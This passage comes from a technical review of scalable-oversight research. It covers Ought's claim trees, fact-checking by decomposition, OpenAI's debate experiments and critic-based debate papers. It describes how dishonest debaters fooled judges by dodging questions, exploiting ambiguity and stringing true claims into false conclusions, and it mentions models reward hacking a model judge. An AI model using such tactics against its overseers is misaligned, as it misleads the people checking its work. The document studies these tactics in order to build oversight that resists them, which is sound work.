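which is less than 4%. The opposing expert may have picked the best available quotation and the judge may have weighed it correctly, and the verdict is still wrong.

Scattered evidence also makes it hard to support true claims. A reviewer can show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. Ought gives the example of a paragraph about a character named Ruth who deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but none of its sentences conveys much about the film's quality. It is also nearly four times as long as the 200-character limit on quotations for a sub-claim. If seven sentences each raise the odds of a claim by half, a judge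 who starts at 50% reaches 60% after reading one of them and 94% after reading all seven.

Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They probably would when the evidence adds up sentence by sentence, since the expert could give each scene its own sub-claim. Irony and tone are harder because they can depend on how a paragraph builds up. A judge might need to read the whole paragraph, which is still far shorter than the review.

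Experts' mistakes in writing the claims and choosing the quotations contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims. One such mistake is making a sub-claim too specific. To support "the reviewer admired the lead actor", an expert might write "the reviewer called it the best performance of the year" when the review only called it superb. The root claim is true, but a careful judge has to reject the sub-claim, and under Ought's rule, rejecting one step means rejecting the whole tree. It is therefore better for experts to make sub-claims no stronger than the root claim needs.

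### How often do models write valid steps?

The leap in the Chinese film tree is common in arguments that language models write. Much of the evidence for this comes from work on entailment trees, which are claim trees in which each group of sub-claims should imply the statement above it and the lowest statements come from a trusted source. Researchers had mostly tested whether systems that build these trees reach the right answer, which a system can do with a bad argument. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) examined the individual steps.

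They collected about 1,000 splits written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, each breaking a possible answer to a question into two or three sub-claims. The questions came from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators rated whether each sub-claim was relevant, whether it merely repeated the others and, for the science questions, whether it was true. They also rated the sufficiency of the whole split from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

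Only 27% of the splits passed. Almost half contained an irrelevant sub-claim, and 36% contained a redundant one. The models were better at arguing for true statements than the 27% suggests, because some of the splits were written to support wrong answers. On the science questions, where false sub-claims counted against a split, all of those splits failed, as they should have.

One HotpotQA question asks which director made the "several mob movies" that the actor Frank Vincent had appeared in. To support the answer Ralph De Vito, a model wrote three sub-claims: Vincent appeared in the film *Remedy*, he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and De Vito directed several mob movies. None of these establishes that Vincent appeared in De Vito's mob movies. The same argument would work for Martin Scorsese, another of the options. As with the Chinese film, two sub-claims mention similar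 things and the reader assumes they are the same.

Weir and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the valid splits. Their measure counts precision more heavily than recall, since one bad step can ruin a tree:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{0.25\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

GPT-4, given the annotators' rubric and some examples, scored 59 out of 100 on the science questions and 53 on HotpotQA. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored 66 and 56 after training on GPT-4's ratings. On the science questions its precision was 68%, so nearly a third of the splits it accepted were invalid. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be considerably better.

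Even an imperfect checker was useful. Weir and colleagues built a system called TreeWise, which generates many possible splits of a statement, discards those that its checkers reject, and repeats the process on the sub-claims until documents support them. When they replaced its ordinary checkers with ones trained on GPT-4's ratings, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.2% on 340 science questions answered from a clean collection of facts, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on 419 HotpotQA questions. Generating extra splits and discarding the bad ones may therefore be a practical way to build trees when a model is the expert.

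### When splitting helps automated fact-checking

Automated fact-checkers provide far more data on splitting than experiments with people do. Usually, one model splits a text into sub-claims, a search finds evidence for each, and another model (the judge, called a verifier in this literature) estimates whether the evidence supports the sub-claim. A rule then combines the estimates. The tree has only one level of sub-claims, and normally nobody checks whether they together amount to the original claim.

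Reports conflict on whether splitting a claim into sub-claims works better than judging it whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites two earlier systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, as evidence that splitting improves fact-checking. But *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a specialised judge of the same name, reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised judges. Splitting also took two to four times as much computation, because each claim produced two to four sub-claims to check.

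In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain the conflict by comparing unsplit texts with three ways of splitting them. FActScore is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, VeriScore keeps only facts that can be verified, and the third method comes from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. The table gives results for 382 WiCE claims and for 184 ChatGPT answers from the FELM dataset, which are about twice as long. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

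| Texts | Judge | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On WiCE, splitting slightly improved the weak judge AlignScore with two of the three methods and made the strong judge MiniCheck worse with all three. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak judges and harms strong ones. The FELM results fit this conclusion less well, since GPT-4o-mini gained two points with VeriScore. On another measure, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), MiniCheck improved by about 20 points on FELM. Its balanced accuracy rose by two points at most, so the F1 gain probably reflects a change in how readily it accepted answers more than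 a better ability to tell good ones from bad.

Their explanation is a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the judge's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for its simpler pieces. Searching once for evidence goes wrong with probability $e_r$. Repeated searches go wrong with a larger total probability $E_r$, and the splitting itself introduces errors with probability $E_d$. Performance is then

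$$A(k_o)(1-e_r)\ \text{without splitting},\qquad A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)\ \text{with it}.$$

Suppose that $e_r$ and $E_d$ are 5% and $E_r$ is 15%. If a weak judge is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on pieces, splitting raises overall accuracy from 57% to 65%. If a strong judge is 85% accurate on whole texts and 92% accurate on pieces, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 74%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, so the formula shows how splitting could harm a good judge but can't be used to predict when it will.

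A further experiment supports the idea. Each text combined one to nine claims from Bing Chat answers, and GPT-4o split it into a fixed number of pieces. For texts with one claim, F1 fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 in nine pieces. For texts with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 in six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 in nine.

Hu and colleagues also sorted the splitting errors into four groups: leaving out context, ambiguity, cutting too finely, and changing the meaning. For example, one text says that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which a judge who sees only that sentence cannot interpret. VeriScore dropped the sentence about success altogether. When a model looked for such errors and revised the splits,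 FActScore's balanced accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Much of the harm there apparently came from bad splits and could be repaired.

Splitting does not always help with longer texts, however. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, gave MiniCheck the right evidence from the start, so failed searches could not explain its errors. Its average score over five tests was 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 on split ones. Splitting lowered the score by about 4 points on claims that combine two facts, 10 on three-fact claims and 14 on four-fact claims (from 67.0 to 53.1). The complicated texts that Hu and colleagues found to benefit from splitting were complicated in a different way. Joining nine separate claims produces a long list, which is easy to take apart. In a claim that combines four facts, each may help to identify what another is about, and splitting can cut those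 connections.

Zheng and Lee propose having one model reason through the whole claim instead of splitting it. This is sensible when the model can read all the evidence at once, but factored evaluation is for cases where the judge cannot.

The best size of sub-claim also differs between judges. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured size as

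$$\text{atomicity}=\log_2(\text{number of facts}),$$

so that a sub-claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and one with four facts has atomicity 2. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident at atomicity 0, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident at 2. Lu and colleagues then trained a system to keep splitting for as long as this made the judge more confident. On claims from the search assistant Perplexity with two or four facts, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. On similar claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose as well but accuracy barely changed or fell. Confidence is therefore a risky target for anyone designing trees.

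Lu's system also splits too little for some texts. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, applied it to texts from four datasets, ranging from single sentences to whole responses, and got an average of 1.7 sub-claims per text. On long Bing Chat answers, it recognised only 8% of the unsupported ones. A mostly correct answer can contain one error that is easy to miss unless it is separated from the rest. FActScore split too much, producing an average of 22.9 sub-claims, including truisms such as that a certain date is a date.

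Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter, aiming for sub-claims that are the right size for the judge, can be verified, follow from the original text, together cover all of it, and make sense on their own. A split of a compound claim is sufficient if its sub-claims cover the whole claim. The splitter produced 8.1 sub-claims on average. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, was 71.8%, compared with 65.9% for Lu's system and 65.5% for FActScore. VeriScore reached 69.8% without any special training, so a moderate number of sub-claims may account for much of the advantage.

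The evidence attached to each sub-claim matters too. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 claims from Twitter rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked the passages relevant to each sub-claim and labelled the sub-claim true, false or unverified. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims under several conditions.

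| What the model saw with the claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated, correct labels | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated, no labels | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence, correct labels | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence, no labels | 0.549 |

Splitting the claim gave a statistically significant improvement in F1 only when the sub-claims had matched evidence and correct labels. Two other datasets had neither labels nor matched passages. On MMM-Fact, a collection of claims from many fields, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On a set of claims about COVID-19, F1 dropped slightly, but the drop was not significant.

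The 0.627 is an upper limit on what a working system could achieve, because the model had correct labels showing which parts of the claim are true. When Qwen predicted the labels itself, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The 0.596 was higher than the unsplit claim's score by less than the variation between runs. Ought's trees have matched evidence by design, since every sub-claim comes with its own quotations, but the labels have to come from judges who may be wrong.

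## Letting an opponent challenge the tree

A judge who checks a step sees only what the expert chose to put there. A skilled expert can make the support for a false claim look about as good as the support for a true one, in which case the judge learns very little from it. Suppose experts can find convincing support for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If half the claims in a batch are true, a claim with convincing support has a 53% chance of being true, barely more than the 50% chance for a claim picked at random.

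Now add an opponent who knows the material as well as the first expert. If the opponent finds a damaging objection to 80% of the well-supported false claims, but can make one stick against only 10% of the well-supported true ones, the odds that a surviving claim is true are

$$\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.8\times0.2}\approx 5,$$

or about 84%. The numbers are invented, but the condition behind them is general: an opponent helps only if good objections are easier to find against false claims than against true ones. An opponent who can't say what is wrong, or whom the other side can easily shake off, loses that advantage.

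### Rebuttals made of quotations

Ought let opponents rebut a step only with further quotations, so they couldn't point out that something was missing. This was a serious limit, since missing evidence contributed to most of the false acceptances.

In the tree about the film banned in China, the opponent needed to write something like "No sub-claim says that the politics were what pleased the reviewer". That takes fewer than 70 of the 200 available characters, so space was not the problem. Once somebody has pointed out the gap, the judge can confirm it by rereading the four sub-claims.

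Ought proposed letting opponents write their own claims, each with supporting quotations and each open to rebuttal. The first expert needs a chance to reply because an opponent who can write freely can also lie. Suppose the opponent writes that the review never mentions the lead actor. A judge who hasn't read the review can't check this, but the first expert can refute it with a single quotation. If the expert doesn't provide one, the judge has some reason to believe the opponent. Ought did not test the proposal. If every rebuttal can have its own rebuttal, the tree soon becomes too large to judge, and somebody has to decide which disputes to pursue.

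### Why free argument failed

*Writeup* describes attempts by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues to solve this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Their experts understood a physics problem that their judges did not. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) One expert honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

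The team had also tried questions about a text the judge couldn't see. It preferred physics questions because they require the judge to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts.

At first the experts took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who could question the experts and spent about an hour on a problem. The dishonest expert dodged questions. In one debate the honest expert asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied within the iceberg. The dishonest expert pretended not to know what "varying" meant and replied with a different question. Judges also lost track of which objections had been answered.

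Closer reading might not have helped. Beth Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to look into. The physicists can often tell, so the team looked for rules that would use their knowledge.

### The structured rules

The rules that Barnes and colleagues arrived at in 2019 work as follows.

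1. One expert defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the statement it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
2. Each expert then objects to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each expert concedes or contests every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument that it attacked.
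4. One contested objection becomes the subject of a new round, which follows the same rules.
5. When nobody contests an objection any more, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

A toy example from the write-up shows how the rounds narrow a dispute. The dishonest expert claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest expert says eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and in the round after that, whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. The judge can settle this last dispute at a glance, without counting the primes up to 20.

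The experts write simultaneously so that neither gains from going first or last, and both must make a case of their own. In the free debates, honest experts seemed to do worse when they only attacked, because the dishonest expert had already framed the problem.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one of the experts was completely honest. Judges can then treat any claim both experts accept as true, and an expert caught in one clear lie loses the debate. Spotting a lie is much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other.

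It is less clear what a judge should conclude from a concession. An expert with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, so experts can object, or concede an objection, for purely tactical reasons. The team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted a conceded objection, but was fairly sure that this was not quite right.

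### Repairs to the rules

Dishonest experts kept finding ways around the rules. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) listed the problems and a repair for each.

Ambiguity was one of the hardest, because 250 characters leave little room for definitions. In one debate, the dishonest expert argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The whole argument fails on either reading, but the next round covers only one part of it, and the dishonest expert can choose whichever reading suits that part.

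The repair is cross-examination, in which the experimenter saves a copy of an expert whenever that expert makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and show the judge the answer. Because the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, it can't adapt its answer to the dispute. The honest expert can attack the step from displacement to spilling if the copy answers "only the ice", or point out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower if it answers "the ice and the air". The opponent can also ask the same question several times, which exposes a copy that answers at random.

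Cross-examination settles the argument about primes in the same way. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range contains two primes, but the dishonest expert has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the range contains only one.

Barnes told Filan that she had first considered making experts write down every claim they might need in advance, but this proved hopeless because nobody can foresee every direction a debate might take. The team couldn't save a copy of a human debater, as it easily could with a language model, so it proposed two substitutes for human debates. The experts could go back to the ambiguous statement and replay the debate from there, or a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer the question.

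Barnes and colleagues also worried about using cross-examination to train models. An expert would gain by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own saved copies. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, this is a strange goal, and the game may have no stable solution.

A dishonest expert can also mislead with claims that are all true but together suggest something that doesn't follow, as in the tree about the banned film. An honest expert who has to dispute one of those claims won't find a false one. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question about the whole argument to every round: given what both sides have said here, which answer is better? The honest expert can choose this question for the next round and explain the gap there. Ought's opponents had no way to make this rebuttal. The question asks for the better answer because it can be hard to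 say whether a statement is true. For example, it is debatable whether "the king of France is bald" is false or has no truth value, since France has no king.

The rules must also set who chooses the next dispute. In 2019, the team let the dishonest expert choose, as a deliberately hard test. If the choice is random, the dishonest expert can raise the same question whenever their turn comes, and the debate may loop without reaching anything the judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano therefore make an expert give up a small part of their score to choose. If only one expert is willing to do so, that expert chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

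Let $c$ be the price of one choice, $n$ the number of choices needed to reach a flaw, and $G$ the score gained by exposing it. Paying is worthwhile if

$$nc<G.$$

Suppose each choice carries a penalty of 0.05 and finding a flaw earns a reward of 1. An honest expert who knows that the flaw is four choices away loses 0.2 in penalties and gains 0.8 overall. A dishonest expert who attacks a sound argument faces the same penalties but never earns the reward, because there is no flaw to find. The scheme works only if the honest expert knows where to look, which may not be true for a very large argument.

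Probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose that the honest answer gives a statement a 98% chance of being true, while the dishonest expert says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest expert wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replace winning and losing with a score that makes overconfidence costly. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest expert's average advantage in bits is

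$$0.98\log_2\frac{0.9999}{0.98}+0.02\log_2\frac{0.0001}{0.02}\approx 0.03-0.15=-0.12.$$

The exaggeration gains a little almost every time, but the large loss in the rare cases when the statement is false outweighs those gains.

A related fix handles claims that depend on each other. An honest expert may know that two claims can't both be true but not know which one is false. If the expert gives each claim a 50% probability and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will calculate a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore require the expert to give the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true, which here is zero.

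Neither the write-up nor the update gives a success rate for the repaired rules, so it is unclear how close they came to the 90% target. Barnes told Filan that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, in which people played the game strategically and the team changed the rules in response. She thought the changes had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right dispute, but not obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw. The case for each repair therefore depends mainly on reasoning about incentives and the experience of a small group of players.

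Workers recruited online as judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

### A critic for a model's own answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a much simpler form of debate. One language model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A critic, which like the proposer was not assigned a side, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

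The judge could see the problem and the solution, so the experts had no hidden passage to quote. The baseline was a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. This is a fairer comparison than one with a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Elasky and colleagues could check every verdict, because a program is correct if it passes hidden tests and a grid is correct if it matches the hidden answer exactly.

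They measured the judges by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for correct and for incorrect solutions. With $TP$ and $FP$ for the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ for the numbers of incorrect and correct ones that it rejects,

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right).$$

If 80 out of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, accuracy is 80%, but macro-F1 is only 0.44, the average of an F1 score of 0.89 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones. The difference matters because a proposer's defence tends to make judges accept everything.

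The solve rates in the table show how often each model solved the problems on its own. The gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Experts | Judge | Experts' solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
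| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and made no detectable difference to the other two, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about three to five points.

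The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these two instructions and two others, the larger Qwen pairing's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score in debate barely changed. This reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points, the low end of the paper's overall range of 7 to 16 points. In a sample of debates under the original instructions, the judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to overrule two experts who agreed.

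Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, at least for code. Adding a second consultant that wrote and defended another solution did not significantly improve the larger Qwen pairing, and it made the smaller one 5.6 points worse.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. A critic can give the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails. If the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, rejecting more wrong solutions matters more than accepting more correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning.

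Opus 4.5 differed in that it rejected too many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's opening made it accept 33.3 percentage points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why some pairings benefited and others did not. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. The second is that the expert model must be better at checking solutions than at writing them. This isn't enough on its own, because all the expert models met it, including those in the two pairings that did not benefit.

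The judge also has to check the critic's points. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and looked for signs that it had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings that benefited, judges showed these signs in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B showed them in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but 16% to 31% with one, and Qwen3-4B fell from 61% to 67% without a critic to 25% to 53% with one. These two judges took the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it instead of testing it. Each figure is uncertain by 10 to 13 points, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is much larger.

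Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the comparison can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which adds a mathematics task, gives a simpler condition: debate helps when the weak judge's capability is above some threshold.

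A further test gives better evidence about the gap between critic and judge because it changed only the judge. The researchers gave the debates from the larger Qwen pairing to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the experts. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but barely changed in debate, from 0.833 to 0.837, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A judge that can already find the mistakes benefits less from a critic, so being above a capability threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

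The evidence that judges need to check the critic is weaker. In the pairings that benefited, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of it, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Copying would have been fairly safe here because the critics were free to agree with a correct solution, and most of their mistakes were failures to notice an error. Copying a critic that had learned to mislead would be less safe, but this experiment did not include one.

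All of the measurable gain came from the critic's opening speech. Removing the later speeches from both sides made no detectable difference to macro-F1. In the pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict with and without those speeches 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent critique would therefore have achieved about the same result with less computation.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems against OpenAI's elaborate rules, which rely on later rounds to catch a dishonest expert. A critic can show that a program is wrong just by naming an input that makes it fail, and the proposer had no instructions to defend a wrong solution. In the physics debates, one expert was trying to deceive the judge and could often evade the first objection.

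Elasky and colleagues also did not train their models to debate, and they leave open whether the later speeches would be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that debate as a whole can be useful in training. When a single model was trained on mathematics problems with rewards from a model judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The model was learning to get high rewards from the judge instead of solving the problems. This failure is known as reward hacking, and training with debate reduced it.

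## Collecting judgments on each step and combining them into a verdict

In Ought's experiment, participants rated individual steps, and a formula combined their ratings into a verdict. No one decided who was right after hearing both sides, as a debate judge does. The verdict depends on what the question asks, how much the participants disagree, and which formula the experimenter picks.

### What the judges have to answer

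Ought asked the judge of a lower step, "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" For the top step, it asked how likely the root claim was, "assuming all of the subclaims are true."

The top question is conditional because its judge has not seen the quotations and cannot tell whether the sub-claims are true. Without the assumption, that judge would have to guess, and a doubtful sub-claim would count against the tree twice: once in the guess and once in the rating from whoever did see the quotations. With $R$ for the root claim and $S$ for "all the sub-claims are true",

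$$P(R)=P(R\mid S)\,P(S)+P(R\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S).$$

The top judge estimates $P(R\mid S)$, and the other judges' ratings bear on $P(S)$. Nobody estimates $P(R\mid\text{not }S)$, the chance that the root claim is true even though a sub-claim is false. Leaving that term out gives a lower bound on $P(R)$. If the top judge says 90% and there is an 80% chance that the sub-claims are all true, the root claim is at least 72% likely.

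A rating of 50% is easy to misread because a worthless step tends to get a middling rating instead of a low one. Irrelevant quotations leave a judge where they started, which for Ought's root claims was around 50%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to arguments that an AI system is safe, describes the same problem, where a claim may look probable after the evidence only because it looked probable before. One measure it discusses is the difference the evidence makes, $P(C\mid E)-P(C)$ for a claim $C$ and evidence $E$. Ought had bare-claim ratings for its root claims but not for its sub-claims, so it couldn't have calculated this difference for most steps.

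Ratings of different steps are also easier to compare if the judges read similar amounts, and Ought recommended that future experiments set the same reading limit for every step at every depth.

A reading limit achieves little if the same person sees several steps. Someone who has just found a sub-claim dubious may also mark down the root claim, despite the instruction to assume that the sub-claim is true, so the same doubt counts against both steps. Ought wanted a larger pool of participants to address this.

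### From ratings to a verdict

Turning several people's ratings of a step into one number is called ensembling, and Ought did it by taking a percentile. Sort $m$ ratings from lowest to highest. The $p$-th percentile is at position

$$1+(m-1)\frac{p}{100}$$

in the list, with a proportional value when the position falls between two ratings. For ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is at position 1.75, three quarters of the way from 10% to 20%, which gives 17.5%. The mean and the median are both 25%. A low percentile is the cautious choice because it follows the more sceptical judges.

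The step counts as valid if this number is above a threshold. Ought accepted a tree only if every step was valid, which is the weakest-link rule. Here is an invented tree with three sub-claims, and therefore four steps, scored under three settings that Ought tried.

| Step | Four judges' ratings | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims to root | 60, 75, 85, 90 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 80 |
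| Quotations to sub-claim A | 55, 75, 85, 95 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 80 |
| Quotations to sub-claim B | 25, 60, 80, 90 | 26.1 | 51.3 | 70 |
| Quotations to sub-claim C | 70, 80, 90, 95 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 85 |
| Threshold | | 29 | 50 | 75 |
| Verdict | | Reject | Accept | Reject |

Sub-claim B determines the verdict each time. Under the 1st-percentile setting, the verdict depends almost entirely on the one judge who wrote 25. If that judge had written 30, the figure would be 30.9 and the tree would pass.

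When the percentile is very low, a step's result also depends on the number of judges. If one rating in ten is carelessly low, at least one such rating appears in 34% of steps with four judges and 65% of steps with ten. The number of judges per step varied in Ought's data, so the same rule was stricter on some steps than on others.

### Disagreement and the choice of settings

Judges of the same step disagreed widely, often about whether the claim was more likely true than false. They also leaned towards "true", with a mean rating above 50% for most steps even when the claim was false. Ought would therefore have accepted more false claims if it had used the mean. True claims got higher ratings overall, and a few got high ratings from nearly everyone, but judges never agreed as widely that a false claim was false.

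An irrelevant step should already get about 50%, so with a threshold of 50%, a slight tendency to agree is enough to make it pass.

The results varied greatly with the settings. Ought published precision, recall and accuracy for three settings, all using the same depth-2 ratings. The number of accepted trees can be calculated from those figures.

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
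|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every tree would give an accuracy of 25 out of 49, or 0.51. The last setting gets only two more trees right.

Another setting can be worked out from a remark in Ought's analysis. The weakest step had a 25th percentile below 25% in nine trees for false claims and in only one tree for a true claim. Rejecting just those ten claims would keep 23 of the 24 true claims, but also 16 of the 25 false ones. Accuracy would be 0.65, about as good as the best row in the table, but with the opposite kind of mistake. A very low rating for the weakest step was therefore a bad sign for the root claim, but most false claims had no such step.

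Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. It had fixed a threshold in advance based on earlier work, but considered the new set-up too different for that threshold to be useful. Only a small part of the range of possible settings gave high accuracy and precision, so the same setting would probably score below 0.67 on new trees. Choosing the setting on one batch of trees and scoring it on another would be a fairer test. Ought also thought the disagreement showed that participants did not understand the task well enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

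Language models used as judges can lean towards "true" even more strongly. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. These misses had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A veto, under which any four models could reject a piece of feedback, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

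The veto is equivalent to Ought's middle setting. If "valid" counts as 100 and "invalid" as 0, the 25th percentile of 14 votes falls below 50 exactly when at least four judges object. Both groups corrected for agreeable judges in much the same way, and Jain and colleagues also needed labelled examples to find the right number of votes. The veto still let through 69% of the invalid feedback, because a voting rule can't count objections that judges don't raise. The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may object more readily.

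### How errors compound

The weakest-link rule gives judges many chances to reject a good tree. Suppose that a valid step passes with probability $a$, a flawed step passes with probability $b$, and judgments on different steps are independent. A true tree with $n$ valid steps and a false tree of the same size with $k$ flaws then pass with probabilities

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})=a^n,\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false})=b^k a^{\,n-k}.$$

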